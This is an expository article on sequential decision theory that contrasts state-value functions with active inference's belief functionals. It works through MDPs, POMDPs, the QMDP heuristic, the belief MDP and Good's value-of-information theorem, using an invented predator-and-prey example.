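# Value functions over states and functionals of beliefs: how each definition of good behaviour handles the search for information

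## States, beliefs and the two definitions of good behaviour

In a sequential decision problem, an agent (an animal, a robot or a computer program) chooses several actions in turn, and its early choices affect what the later ones can achieve. To compare ways of acting, a theorist needs a quantity that good behaviour maximises or minimises. Engineers, economists and computer scientists have mostly used expected total reward, which they compute by assigning a value to each state of the world. In active inference, their theory of behaviour, the neuroscientist Karl Friston and colleagues instead score actions by a quantity that depends on the agent's beliefs about states it cannot see.

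The difference matters for actions that only gather information. Suppose an owl is hunting a mouse that is equally likely to be under either of two bushes. The owl can strike at once or look first. Looking doesn't catch the mouse, but it may help the owl decide where to strike. Whether looking is judged worthwhile depends on what the definition of good behaviour takes into account and on how the owl plans with it.

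### Markov decision processes and the Bellman equation

The Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard model for an agent that always knows its current state, though it may be very unsure what its actions will do. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) defines an MDP by four parts: a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a transition function T(s, a, s′) that gives the probability of reaching state s′ after action a in state s, and a reward function R(s, a) that gives the expected immediate reward.

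A decision process is Markov if the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. Sutton and Barto (2018), in the standard textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, treat this as a requirement on how the modeller describes the state. In the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, they say the state must include everything about the past that makes a difference to the future. They also allow states that are partly or wholly mental, such as not being sure where an object is.

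The agent receives a reward, a single number, at each step and aims to maximise the expected sum of these rewards. If the process has no natural end, the modeller usually shrinks later rewards by a discount factor γ below 1 to keep the sum finite. A policy is a rule that picks an action for each state or, when time is limited, for each combination of state and number of decisions left. Writers on active inference instead use "policy" for a fixed sequence of actions, a difference that Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020) point out in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*. Control theory usually calls such a sequence an open-loop plan.

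The value function over states gives, for each state, the expected total reward that the agent will collect from there onwards. It depends on the policy, and the highest attainable values satisfy the Bellman optimality equation, which bears the name of the mathematician Richard Bellman. With t decisions left it reads

$$V_t(s) = \max_a \Big[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\, V_{t-1}(s') \Big], \qquad V_0(s) = 0.$$

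The value of a state is the immediate reward of the best action plus the average value of the states that may follow, assuming the agent keeps choosing well. With no time limit, the subscripts disappear and the same function V appears on both sides of the equation, leaving one equation to solve for each state. A policy is Bellman optimal if no other policy does better from any state at any time. Da Costa and colleagues prove that every MDP with a finite horizon has at least one such policy, though there may be several.

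Backward induction finds these policies by working back from the end. Da Costa and colleagues trace the method to Ernst Zermelo's 1913 work on chess and illustrate it with a trip to the grocery store. The planner starts with being at the store, works back to the drive, and finishes with putting on shoes. In an example with invented numbers, a shopper at home in socks has three decisions left. Buying groceries at the store is worth 10 and ends the trip. A snack at home is worth 1, and the shopper can have another at the next step. Putting on shoes and driving earn nothing in themselves. Driving requires shoes and reaches the store with probability 0.8. If the car fails to start, the shopper is still at home in shoes. With no discounting, the calculation is as follows.

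1. With one decision left, the best action at the store is to buy, for 10. At home the best action is to snack, for 1, with or without shoes.
2. With two decisions left and shoes on, driving has the value 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 1 = 8.2, and snacking only 1 + 1 = 2. In socks there is no longer time to reach the store, so two snacks (2) beat putting on shoes and then having one snack (1).
3. With three decisions left, in socks, putting on shoes has the value 0 + 8.2 = 8.2. A snack has the value 1 + 2 = 3. The shopper should put on shoes.

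A shopper who looked only at immediate reward would snack three times and end with a total reward of 3. The example also shows why a policy for a limited horizon has to depend on the time left. A shopper wearing socks should put on shoes if three decisions remain, but snack if only two remain.

### Hidden states and the belief update

The owl cannot see which bush hides the mouse, so the mouse's position is a hidden state. The model for such cases is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Kaelbling and colleagues obtain it by adding a finite set of observations and an observation function O(s′, a, o) to an MDP. The function gives the probability of observing o when action a has led to state s′. The agent still aims to maximise expected reward, but it receives an observation instead of the state.

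An agent could simply react to whatever it observed last. For a robot in an office building, Kaelbling and colleagues note, this would mean doing the same thing in every corridor that looks the same. They have the agent keep a belief instead, a probability b(s) for each hidden state. A single best guess would lose too much, since an owl that is 51% sure of the left bush and an owl that is 99% sure would make the same guess, and only one of them has much reason to look again. After action a and observation o, Bayes' rule gives the new belief b′:

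$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s',a,o)\,\sum_s T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a,b)}.$$

The sum gives the probability of each state after the action, before the observation is taken into account. Multiplying by O gives more weight to the states that make the observation likely, and dividing by the denominator, the overall probability of the observation, makes the probabilities add up to 1.

For the owl, suppose that the mouse stays put and that a look yields a correct report 90% of the time, whichever bush the mouse is under. The prior probability of "left" is 0.5. After a report of "left" the posterior is

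$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.5}{0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 0.5} = \frac{0.45}{0.50} = 0.9.$$

If the errors are independent, a second report of "left" would raise the probability to 0.81/0.82, or about 0.988. A second report of "right" would return it to 0.5.

When the agent's actions also change the state, the prediction step starts to matter. Kaelbling and colleagues work through a corridor of four squares in which the third is the goal and the other three look identical. A move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way. If a wall blocks the move, the agent stays where it is. The agent begins with a probability of one third on each of the identical squares, moves east, and does not see the goal. Its belief over the four squares becomes 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. If it had started in the second square, it would probably have reached the goal, so not seeing the goal is evidence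 that it started elsewhere. After it moves east again and still does not see the goal, the probability that it is in the last square is 0.736.

A planner that knows the current belief also does not need a full record of past actions and observations, because the record would add no information about the present state. The planner can therefore treat the belief itself as the state and define a value function over beliefs.

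### Functionals, entropy and information gain

An ordinary function takes a state or a number and returns a number, while a functional takes a function as its input. A belief is a function because it assigns a probability to every hidden state, so any rule that turns a belief into a number is a functional of beliefs. Expected reward is one example. If a hit gives a reward of 1 and a miss gives 0, striking left under the belief (0.9, 0.1) has an expected reward of 0.9.

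Entropy is another, and it measures how spread out a belief is. Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, gave it its place in the theory of information. Its formula is

$$H(b) = -\sum_s b(s) \ln b(s),$$

and with natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The owl's prior of 0.5 has an entropy of 0.693 nats, the most that two possibilities allow. At 0.9 the entropy is 0.325 nats, and at certainty it is zero. Entropy takes no account of which bush the owl favours, or of what a mouse is worth.

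The Kullback–Leibler divergence compares two distributions over the same states:

$$D_{KL}[q \,\|\, p] = \sum_s q(s) \ln \frac{q(s)}{p(s)}.$$

The Kullback-Leibler divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. From the owl's prior (0.5, 0.5) to its posterior (0.9, 0.1), it is 0.9 ln 1.8 + 0.1 ln 0.2, or 0.368 nats. Swapping the two distributions gives 0.511 nats, so the divergence is not a distance in the everyday sense.

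Information gain is the fall in entropy that the agent should expect from an observation before making it. It equals the divergence of the new belief from the old one, averaged over the possible observations. On the owl's first look, "left" and "right" are equally likely and either report lowers the entropy from 0.693 to 0.325 nats, so the information gain is 0.368 nats.

A second look is less informative. Starting from a belief of 0.9, the owl has an 82% chance of a report that agrees with the first, which would lower the entropy to 0.066 nats, and an 18% chance of one that contradicts it, which would raise the entropy to 0.693 nats. The expected entropy is 0.179 nats, so the information gain is 0.146 nats. A single observation can therefore leave an agent less certain, although observations cannot increase entropy on average, and repeating the same look yields less information as the agent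 becomes more certain.

### One contrast, three choices

In *Sophisticated Inference* (2020 preprint, published in *Neural Computation* in 2021), Friston, Da Costa and colleagues write that active inference "replaces value functions with functionals of (Bayesian) beliefs". This functional is expected free energy, which an agent lowers by bringing about outcomes it prefers and by gaining information. They say that conventional optimal control and reinforcement learning maximise value as a function of hidden states, and that ignoring uncertainty about those states recovers these schemes from active inference. They acknowledge that their recursive planning equation formally resembles Bellman's, since both score an action by its immediate consequences plus what follows, but say that theirs deals with functions of belief distributions rather than functions of states.

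There are three separate choices inside this contrast, and a designer can make each of them without settling the other two.

One difference between the two definitions is what they assign value to. A value function over states measures how good it is for the mouse to be on the left and for the owl to know it, while a functional of beliefs measures how good it is for the owl to be 90% sure that the mouse is on the left.

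The designer must also decide whether the agent's later actions can depend on what it observes. An open-loop plan, such as "look, then strike left", fixes every action in advance, while a closed-loop plan, such as "look, then strike wherever the report points", has a branch for each report. Both plans can use the same beliefs and rewards. Friston and colleagues wrote in 2020 that most applications of active inference chose among open-loop plans. As an alternative, they proposed sophisticated inference, which searches over the beliefs that the agent would hold after each possible outcome.

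Finally, information may or may not count as a reward in itself. If it does not, a look can still have a value of information, meaning the extra reward that the owl expects because it can act on the report. If it does, the 0.368 nats go directly into the score. The two quantities can differ, although Friston and colleagues list the economists' value of information as another name for information gain. If the owl has nothing to gain by striking, the look still yields 0.368 nats, but its value of information is zero.

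Researchers disagree about this last choice. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Sutton and Barto advise against rewarding subgoals, because a chess program that earns reward for capturing pieces may find ways to capture them and still lose the game. They think the reward should specify what the designer wants and leave the method to the agent. Friston and colleagues see it as an advantage of expected free energy that it drives an agent to seek information beyond what its task needs, because this lets the theory account for curiosity.

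The main approaches combine the three choices in different ways:

| Approach | Value attaches to | Plan anticipates observations | Information rewarded for itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning in an MDP | States | Yes, the agent sees each new state | No |
| Planning in a POMDP, as in Kaelbling and colleagues | Beliefs | Yes | No |
| Expected reward of a fixed action sequence | Beliefs | No | No |
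| Active inference over fixed action sequences | Beliefs | No | Yes |
| Sophisticated inference | Beliefs | Yes | Yes |

The second and last rows differ only in the final column. Friston and colleagues make much the same distinction when they compare their scheme, sophisticated inference, with Bayes-adaptive reinforcement learning, which also plans over the agent's changing beliefs. They write that the key difference is the objective, since the older method accepts any reward function, while sophisticated inference uses expected free energy, which they derive from first principles.

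## Testing whether a value function over states can recommend a search

Friston and colleagues claim that state-value schemes ignore uncertainty about hidden states. One way to test this is to take a problem in which a search would be worthwhile, solve it with a value function over states, and see whether the solution includes the search. The prey problem adds payoffs to the previous section's owl example, which had two bushes and a 90% reliable look. The problem is invented, with numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic short.

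### The prey problem

A predator knows that its prey is in the left or the right burrow, with probability 0.5 each. The prey stays where it is. At each step the predator can do one of the following:

- Strike left or strike right. Either strike ends the episode. It earns 10 if the prey is in that burrow and −10 if it is not.
- Look. This costs 1 and produces a report that names the correct burrow 90% of the time. Errors in repeated looks are independent.
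- Wait. This costs 0.5 and reveals nothing.

There is no discounting, and no deadline unless the text mentions one.

Waiting serves as a control for looking. Both leave the prey in place and the predator free to strike at the next step. They differ only in that looking carries a larger penalty and returns a report, so a method can rank looking above waiting only if it values the report.

### Solving it with the state known

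Suppose first that the predator can see where the prey is. The problem is then an MDP with two states, and the value of each state is 10, because the predator strikes the correct burrow at once. To compare the actions we need action values. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards:

$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,V(s').$$

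Waiting has a penalty of 0.5 and leads to a state with value 10, so its action value is 9.5. Looking has a penalty of 1 and leads to the same state, so its action value is 9. The last column below averages the values over the predator's actual belief, for use later.

| Action | Prey on the left | Prey on the right | Average at 50:50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strike left | 10 | −10 | 0 |
| Strike right | −10 | 10 | 0 |
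| Wait | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Look | 9 | 9 | 9 |

In both states, looking has a lower action value than waiting or striking the correct burrow. The formula for Q contains the reward and transition functions but not the observation function, so the accuracy of the look doesn't affect these values. Looking and waiting have the same transitions, so their action values differ by exactly the difference in their immediate rewards, whatever the reward for a strike and however long the predator has.

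Bayes' rule gives the same answer. If a predator is certain the prey is in the left burrow and then receives a report of "right", its new probability for the left burrow is (0.1 × 1)/(0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0) = 1. When an agent knows the state, no observation can change its belief, so none can change its best action.

The argument also holds without a lower-penalty alternative such as waiting. If a look carries a penalty c and leaves the state unchanged, its action value without discounting or a deadline is V(s) − c. This is below V(s), so some other action must be better. A look with a penalty can be optimal in a known state only in unusual cases where every action carries a penalty and looking is the least penalized way to pass the time, and even then the information it returns adds nothing to its value.

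All this applies to actions that only provide information. Many actions also change the world. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that a robot moving forward may crash and learn that it is in a dead end. A plan made with the state known can include such a move, but only because of where it takes the robot.

### Acting on the most likely state

A predator that cannot see the prey could still borrow the known-state solution. The simplest way is to treat the most probable state as the true one. Spaan (2012), in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, writes this most-likely-state heuristic as

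$$\pi_{MLS}(b) = \pi^*_{MDP}\big(\arg\max_s b(s)\big),$$

where π*MDP is the optimal policy for the known-state problem. It is a familiar shortcut in robotics. According to *Parametric POMDPs for Planning in Continuous State Spaces*, a thesis on robot navigation, localisation software usually maintains a full probability distribution over the robot's position, while the control algorithm often acts as if a single position were correct. Kaelbling and colleagues accept that this is sometimes good enough. At other times, they write, a robot would do better to look for a landmark or read the signs on the wall.

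In the prey problem the two states tie, so the predator picks one and strikes at once, for an expected reward of 0. Like the owl's single best guess, the heuristic treats being 55% sure the same as being 99% sure.

Different payoffs would not make it search either, because it selects only actions that are optimal in at least one state. It therefore leaves out what Arora, Choudhury and Scherer (2018), in *Hindsight is Only 50/50*, call informative actions, which yield an observation but are not part of the optimal policy in any state. The paper proves that the expected value of an observation is never negative, since the agent can ignore it, and that a planner that skips an informative action gives up at least the value of the observation minus the cost of the action. The predator gives up a good deal, since looking once and striking where the report indicates would earn 7 on average.

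Arora and colleagues give the practical example of a drone that searches a grid of nine cells for a car. The drone receives a reward of 100 for reaching the car, −1 for an ordinary move, and −2 for climbing high enough to see the whole grid. A drone that knows where the car is flies straight to it and never climbs. They warn that this causes a problem in imitation learning when engineers train a controller to copy known-state solutions. The controller has no examples of climbing to copy, although climbing would show it where to go.

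### Averaging state values over the belief

The QMDP heuristic, from *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments* (Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling, 1995), uses the whole belief. For each action it averages the known-state action values, weighting each state by its probability, and then takes the action with the highest average:

$$\pi_{QMDP}(b) = \arg\max_a \sum_s b(s)\, Q(s,a).$$

The last column of the table contains these averages for the prey problem. Either strike scores 0, looking scores 9 and waiting scores 9.5, so the predator waits. Waiting reveals nothing, so the belief and the scores are the same at the next step, and the predator waits again. After 20 steps it has lost 10, as much as it would have lost from a failed strike, and it is no closer to striking. With a deadline of ten decisions, it would wait nine times, strike at random on the tenth, and end with an expected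 total of −4.5, compared with 0 for acting on the most likely state.

The score of 9.5 is a future value of 10 minus a penalty of 0.5, and the predator can collect that 10 only if it can see the prey by the time it strikes. As Lauri, Hsu and Pajarinen (2022) explain in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics*, the QMDP formula gives the best expected value assuming that uncertainty about the state will disappear after the current action. Under that assumption, the predator will know the state at the next step whether it looks or waits, and waiting has the smaller penalty.

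The assumption also distorts the decision when the predator is already nearly sure. A strike at a burrow that holds the prey with probability p has an expected reward of 20p − 10, which exceeds the 9.5 that QMDP assigns to waiting only if p is above 0.975. QMDP therefore makes a predator that is 96% sure wait, although it should strike for an expected reward of 9.2. Looking first would yield at most 10 − 1 = 9, even with a perfect report.

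*Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Hauskrecht, 2000) proves that averages of this kind are upper bounds on what any agent can achieve with the real observations. The average of the state values, which is 10 in the prey problem, is a looser bound than QMDP's 9.5. Planners can use such bounds to rule out bad actions early, but the difficulty arises when an optimistic bound is treated as a forecast of what the agent will achieve.

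One possible repair is to calculate the next step exactly, including the effect of the report on the belief, and to use the QMDP estimate only from there on. Hauskrecht found that looking one step ahead tended to improve control in a simulated maze of 20 rooms. With this repair, however, the predator still waits. After one look, its belief in the reported burrow is 0.9, and the QMDP estimates at that belief are 8 for a strike and 9.5 for a wait. The estimated value of looking is therefore −1 + 9.5 = 8.5, compared with −0.5 + 9.5 = 9 for waiting. Waiting scores higher because the QMDP estimate used after the first step still includes free information.

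### Whether QMDP ever looks

QMDP policies can take informative actions, so Spaan's statement that they will not is too strong. Hauskrecht observes in a footnote that QMDP may select investigative actions even if they are never chosen in the fully observable version of the problem. This happens in the prey problem when waiting is not an option. Looking then has the highest average, 9 against 0, so the predator looks until it is more than 95% sure, and then it strikes. It reaches that level when reports for one burrow outnumber those for the other by two.

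Averaging each action's value over the possible states can favour an action that is best in no state. Each strike is excellent in one state and disastrous in the other, while a look is only slightly worse than the best action in both, so the look has the highest average when the state is uncertain enough. The most-likely-state heuristic cannot choose a look for this reason, because it never averages.

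Arora and colleagues overlook this difference when they discuss the tiger problem, a standard test case in which an agent faces two doors with a tiger behind one of them. In their version, opening the safe door gives a reward of 100, opening the other gives 0, and listening gives −1 and always reveals where the tiger is. They conclude that QMDP would open a door at random, but their formula gives a value of 50 for opening either door and 99 for listening, so QMDP would listen.

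The original version, from Kaelbling and colleagues, has harsher payoffs and noisier evidence. Opening the safe door earns 10, opening the tiger's door loses 100, and each listen loses 1. Listening is correct 85% of the time, and after the agent opens a door, the tiger moves to a random side. The optimal policy they calculated for an agent with an unlimited future is to keep listening until it has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other.

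QMDP produces the same behaviour. An agent that could see the tiger would earn 10 at every later step whatever it did now, so the future adds the same amount to every action's score and only the immediate rewards matter. Listening earns −1, and opening a door that is safe with probability p earns 110p − 100 on average, which is higher only if p is above 0.9. One report raises p to 0.85, and a second that agrees raises it to about 0.97.

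The agreement is partly a coincidence. When Kaelbling and colleagues reduced the accuracy of listening to 65%, the optimal policy required a lead of five reports. The QMDP threshold stays at 0.9 because its scores do not depend on accuracy. A lead of four reports gives a probability of 0.92, so QMDP would open the door one report too soon. If the agent could also stand still at a penalty of 0.5, under QMDP it would do so indefinitely, like the predator.

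So QMDP can choose to look, but what the look reveals plays no part in the choice. In the prey problem without the option of waiting, a look scores 9 at the start whether its report is 90% accurate or no better than a coin toss. With a coin-toss report, the predator would keep looking forever.

Sometimes the information arrives only after several steps. Spaan describes a small problem, due to Parr and Russell, in which the agent lands in one of two states that look the same. Action b leads to a reward in one state, and action c does in the other. Taking a third action twice returns the agent to its starting state, but on the way it sees a sign that shows which state this is. The detour's only effect is to change the agent's belief two steps later. Spaan uses the example to show why methods based on MDP solutions find it very hard to plan for such effects.

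Engineers accept these weaknesses because the method takes little computation. Once they have solved the MDP, each decision takes only a weighted average, and solving an MDP is far easier than solving a POMDP exactly. The exact methods Hauskrecht tried could not solve even his 20-room maze. Lauri and colleagues list uses of QMDP in robot navigation, autonomous driving, target tracking and the coordination of several robots, but advise that it is poorly suited to tasks that need explicit information gathering.

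### When state values are enough

State values are enough if the agent sees the state before every decision, or if, at every step, one action is best in all the states it considers possible. For example, a predator large enough to block both burrows with one strike would not need to know which one held the prey. The strike would score 10 in both states, so its average would already equal the upper bound of 10, and no report could improve on it.

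QMDP is also exactly right if the uncertainty does end after one step. If the prey were sure to show itself at the next step whatever the predator did, waiting would be worth 9.5 and looking would waste 0.5. Similarly, Arora and colleagues point out that methods built on MDP solutions work well when the agent gets the information it needs through actions that are rewarding anyway.

QMDP can choose badly even when no useful observations are available. Boutilier, Dean and Hanks (1999) note in *Decision-Theoretic Planning* that an agent that receives no information during execution can do as well with a fixed sequence of actions as with any other plan. In the prey problem without the look, the best such sequence is to strike at once, which has a value of 0. The most-likely-state heuristic finds this sequence, but QMDP waits because it assumes the state will be revealed, which cannot happen here.

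The prey problem supports Friston and colleagues' position on value functions over states. Such a function gives "prey on the left" the value 10 whether or not the predator knows the prey is there. Looking changes only what the predator knows, so it cannot lead to a state of higher value, and the function cannot represent the benefit of looking.

This result comes from attaching values to states, and it does not yet show that an agent needs any goal besides reward. Both heuristics took values calculated for a predator that can see its prey and applied them to one that cannot. The Bayes-optimal policy maximises reward alone but attaches values to beliefs, so it already weighs the reward given up during a search against the reward the search makes possible. *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* (Wei, 2024) remarks that reinforcement learning appears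 only at first glance to lack the information-gain term that active inference includes.

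## Treating the belief as the state: how reward alone can justify a search

A planner can calculate values for a predator that cannot see its prey and must act on a belief, instead of using the values of one that can. The agent always knows its own belief, so the planner can treat the belief as the state of a new decision process and apply Bellman's equation to it, without any new theory of planning.

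### Building the belief MDP

Kaelbling and colleagues call the new process the belief MDP. Its states are the possible beliefs, and its actions are those of the original problem. The planner has to construct its rewards and transitions.

The reward for taking action a at belief b is the expected reward over the hidden states:

$$\rho(b,a) = \sum_s b(s)\,R(s,a).$$

If the agent's model of the world is correct, ρ is the reward it will actually collect on average, because b(s) is then the true probability of state s given everything the agent has seen. Kaelbling and colleagues admit that ρ may seem strange, since it appears to reward the agent for merely believing that it is in a good state. But the agent can't gain by wishful thinking, because Bayes' rule fixes its belief.

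For the transitions, the planner needs the probability of each observation, which is the denominator of Bayes' rule:

$$\Pr(o \mid b,a) = \sum_{s'} O(s',a,o) \sum_s T(s,a,s')\,b(s).$$

Each observation o leads to exactly one new belief, written b^{a,o}. As Wei notes, the update is deterministic, so all the randomness in the new belief comes from the observation. An agent that can receive only two observations can therefore move to at most two new beliefs, even though the set of possible beliefs is infinite.

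With t decisions left, the Bellman equation over beliefs is

$$V_t(b) = \max_a \Big[ \rho(b,a) + \gamma \sum_o \Pr(o \mid b,a)\, V_{t-1}(b^{a,o}) \Big], \qquad V_0(b) = 0.$$

The equation for beliefs has the same form as the equation for known states, except that it averages over observations instead of next states. The observation function O, which did not appear in the known-state action values, now affects both the probability of each observation and the belief that follows, so the accuracy of a look can change the decision to look. The policy that solves this equation is the Bayes-optimal policy.

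The idea of treating the belief as the state developed in control theory and operations research during the 1960s. Monahan (1982), in *A Survey of Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, credits Drake with the first explicit POMDP model and Striebel with proving, for a wide class of control problems, that the belief is a sufficient summary of the past. At about the same time, Åström (1965), in *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I*, and Aoki formulated finite-horizon versions. *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon* (Smallwood and Sondik, 1973) outlined an algorithm to calculate the optimal policy. Kaelbling and colleagues brought this work to artificial intelligence in the 1990s and added a faster algorithm.

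Monahan also counts sequential sampling, which Abraham Wald studied earlier, as a special kind of POMDP. The prey problem is of this kind because it has two hypotheses, each further observation carries a penalty, and the decision maker chooses when to stop and commit.

### Solving the prey problem

Suppose the predator has two decisions left and a belief of 0.5. The value of looking first follows from the definitions.

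1. The immediate reward for looking is −1 in both states, so the expected reward is −1.
2. The probability of a "left" report is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, and the same holds for "right".
3. After either report, the predator gives the reported burrow a probability of 0.9.
4. With one decision left, its best action is to strike that burrow, for 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8.
5. The value of looking is therefore −1 + 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 8 = 7.

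Striking now has a value of 0. Waiting reduces the reward by 0.5 and leaves the predator with the same even odds, so its value is −0.5. Looking has a higher value than either, so the predator should look.

The calculation includes no bonus for information. The 8 is expected reward from prey, which the predator gets because the report lets it choose a better strike. If the report were no better than a coin toss, the belief would stay at 0.5, the later strike would earn 0, and looking would be worth −1. Waiting, the control action that QMDP preferred, now ranks last of the three actions.

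Kaelbling and colleagues stress that a POMDP has no separate class of information-gathering actions. In general, every action both changes the world and gives the agent information, and the Bellman equation expresses the value of both effects in units of reward. If looking might frighten the prey, the designer changes only the transition function. Suppose each look drives the prey away for good with probability q, ending the hunt with zero reward. Looking then has the value −1 + 8(1 − q), which is still better than an immediate strike if q is below 0.875.

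### Why an observation cannot lower the average value

The result follows from the shape of the value function over beliefs, not from the particular numbers. That shape is easiest to see by listing complete plans. With two decisions left, only three plans are ever best in the prey problem. Let p be the probability that the prey is on the left.

| Plan | Reward if prey is left | Reward if prey is right | Expected reward at belief p |
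|---|---|---|---|
| Strike left | 10 | −10 | 20p − 10 |
| Strike right | −10 | 10 | 10 − 20p |
| Look, then strike where the report points | 7 | 7 | 7 |

A plan's expected reward is the average of its rewards in the two states, weighted by the belief, so its graph against p is a straight line. The line for the plan that includes a look is flat because the report is right 90% of the time wherever the prey is. The predator can choose the best plan for its belief, so the optimal value at each p is the highest of the three lines. It falls from 10 at p = 0 to 7 at p = 0.15, stays level until p = 0.85, and rises to 10 at p = 1. The predator should therefore look first when p is between 0.15 and 0.85, and strike without looking otherwise.

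Taking the highest of several straight lines at each point gives a convex curve, meaning that a straight segment joining two points on the curve never passes below it. Smallwood and Sondik showed that the optimal value of any such problem has this convex, piecewise linear form when finitely many decisions remain.

An earlier report, *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete Stateinformation II* (1968), had studied convexity, and Sondik's 1971 doctoral thesis based a method of calculation on it. Kaelbling and colleagues add that when the future is unlimited and rewards are discounted, the value function remains convex but may have infinitely many pieces.

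Convexity matters because of Jensen's inequality. For a convex function, the average of the function's values at several points is at least its value at the average point. The beliefs that may follow an observation average out to the belief before it. A predator at 0.9 that looks again will move to 0.988 with probability 0.82 and to 0.5 with probability 0.18, and 0.82 × 0.988 + 0.18 × 0.5 = 0.9. For an observation that leaves the state unchanged, therefore,

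$$\sum_o \Pr(o \mid b)\,V(b^o) \;\ge\; V(b).$$

With one decision left, the predator's value is 0 at a belief of 0.5 and 8 at both 0.1 and 0.9. A look moves its belief from 0.5 to either 0.1 or 0.9, so its average value rises from 0 to 8. If the action also changes the state, the right-hand side of the inequality uses the belief the agent would hold after the action without an observation. *Leveraging the Value of Information in POMDP Planning* (Laouar, Ho and Sunberg, 2026) uses this form of the inequality to show that planning with observations is never worse than planning without them.

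The inequality holds on average, so a particular report can still lower the value. Suppose one burrow is too deep for a predator to reach. If the predator learns for certain that its prey is in there, its belief becomes more certain but less valuable. Kaelbling and colleagues describe the value function as a bowl, with low values in the uncertain middle, but note that the bowl may be tipped on its side.

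### The value of information and Good's argument

The value of information is the expected gain from being able to act on an observation. The idea goes back to Ronald Howard's information value theory of 1966, which considered a company bidding for a contract and asked what it should pay a clairvoyant who knew the lowest rival bid. For the predator at even odds, a clairvoyant would be worth 10, because it would raise the expected reward from 0 to 10. The 90% reliable report is worth 8, so the predator should get the report if doing so reduces its reward by less than 8, and here the reduction is 1.

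For sequential problems, Wei and Laouar and colleagues take the value of the best policy that uses observations and subtract the value of the best plan that ignores them. This difference already includes the penalty for looking, so with two decisions left at even odds it is 7 − 0 = 7.

In a three-page note of 1967, the statistician I. J. Good gave a general argument for using free evidence. It was a proof about decisions, written in answer to the philosopher A. J. Ayer, as Torsell (2024) explains in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*. Ayer had asked why anyone betting on a horse should prefer a probability based on more evidence, if the probability based on less evidence is also correct relative to that evidence.

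In Good's set-up, an agent chooses among acts A_j whose utilities u_ij depend on which hypothesis H_i is true. A free experiment has possible outcomes E_k. The agent can choose now, or see the outcome and then choose. Good proved that

$$\sum_k \max_j \sum_i P(H_i)P(E_k \mid H_i)\,u_{ij} \;\ge\; \max_j \sum_k \sum_i P(H_i)P(E_k \mid H_i)\,u_{ij}.$$

The left side is the expected utility of choosing after the experiment, and the right side is that of choosing before it. For the predator at even odds, each entry below is what one strike contributes to expected utility under one report, already weighted by that report's probability.

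| | Report "left" | Report "right" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strike left | 4 | −4 | 0 |
| Strike right | −4 | 4 | 0 |
| Better strike for each report | 4 | 4 | 8 |

A predator that strikes without looking must pick one row and take its total, while one that looks first can pick the larger number in each column. Those larger numbers always add up to at least the total of the best single row, which proves the result.

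The gain is positive exactly when no single act is best under every possible outcome. Torsell's condition is slightly different and not quite right: it says the gain is strictly positive unless the set of best acts is the same for every outcome. At a belief of 0.9, a report of "left" makes striking left the only best act, while a report of "right" returns the predator to even odds, where both strikes are equally good. The two sets differ, but striking left is in both, so the predator gains nothing from the report.

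At 0.9 the look still has an information gain of 0.146 nats, but its value of information is zero if the predator must then strike. Laouar and colleagues note more generally that neither the entropy of the belief nor that of the observations is enough to determine the value of information. Their planner uses this value to save computation, ignoring observations at beliefs where using them would improve the result by less than a set percentage.

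Good's theorem assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, updates by Bayes' rule, and expects to still do both once the evidence arrives. It also assumes that collecting the evidence does not itself reduce utility or alter the facts on which the payoffs depend. Graves (1989) argues that Good's proof does not account for time, and explicitly extends it to evidence that the agent does not yet have.

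The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz describes a variant of Newcomb's problem in which declining free information can be rational. A reliable predictor has put a large prize in a closed box only if it expected the agent to take that box alone and leave a smaller, visible prize. The agent may look inside first, and the predictor has accounted for how the agent will respond to what it sees. An agent that looks will want both prizes whatever it sees, so looking is evidence that the box is empty. Under evidential decision theory, where an act's value depends on what the act indicates about the world, the agent should therefore not look. The case does not arise in an ordinary POMDP because the hidden state does not depend on a forecast of the agent's policy.

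A more practical limitation is that the theorem uses the agent's own probabilities. A predator that wrongly believes its eyes are 90% reliable, when they are no better than chance, expects 7 from looking once and striking but will average −1. Torsell finds the distinction between expected and actual gains as early as 1931, in the work of the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson. In one argument, Hosiasson showed that a bettor with more evidence actually gains at least as much as one with less, provided that the bettor's probabilities match the real frequencies. Her second argument doesn't require that condition, but its conclusion is only about expected gains.

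### How the horizon changes the value of a look

Good's proof compares one choice with another, but the predator may be able to look several times. The value of a report then depends on what the predator can do after receiving it.

At a belief of 0.9, a strike is worth 8. If the predator can look only once before striking, an agreeing report makes the strike worth 9.76 and a contradictory one makes it worth 0. Looking is therefore worth −1 + 0.82 × 9.76 + 0.18 × 0 = 7, which is 1 less than striking immediately. If the predator can look once more after a contradictory report, that branch is worth 7 instead of 0. Looking now is then worth −1 + 8 + 0.18 × 7 = 8.26, which is more than 8, so the predator should look.

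| Decisions left | Value at 0.5 | Best action | Value at 0.9 | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Strike | 8 | Strike |
| 2 | 7 | Look | 8 | Strike |
| 3 | 7 | Look | 8.26 | Look |
| 4 | 7.26 | Look | 8.26 | Look |
| No deadline | 7.32 | Look | 8.32 | Look |

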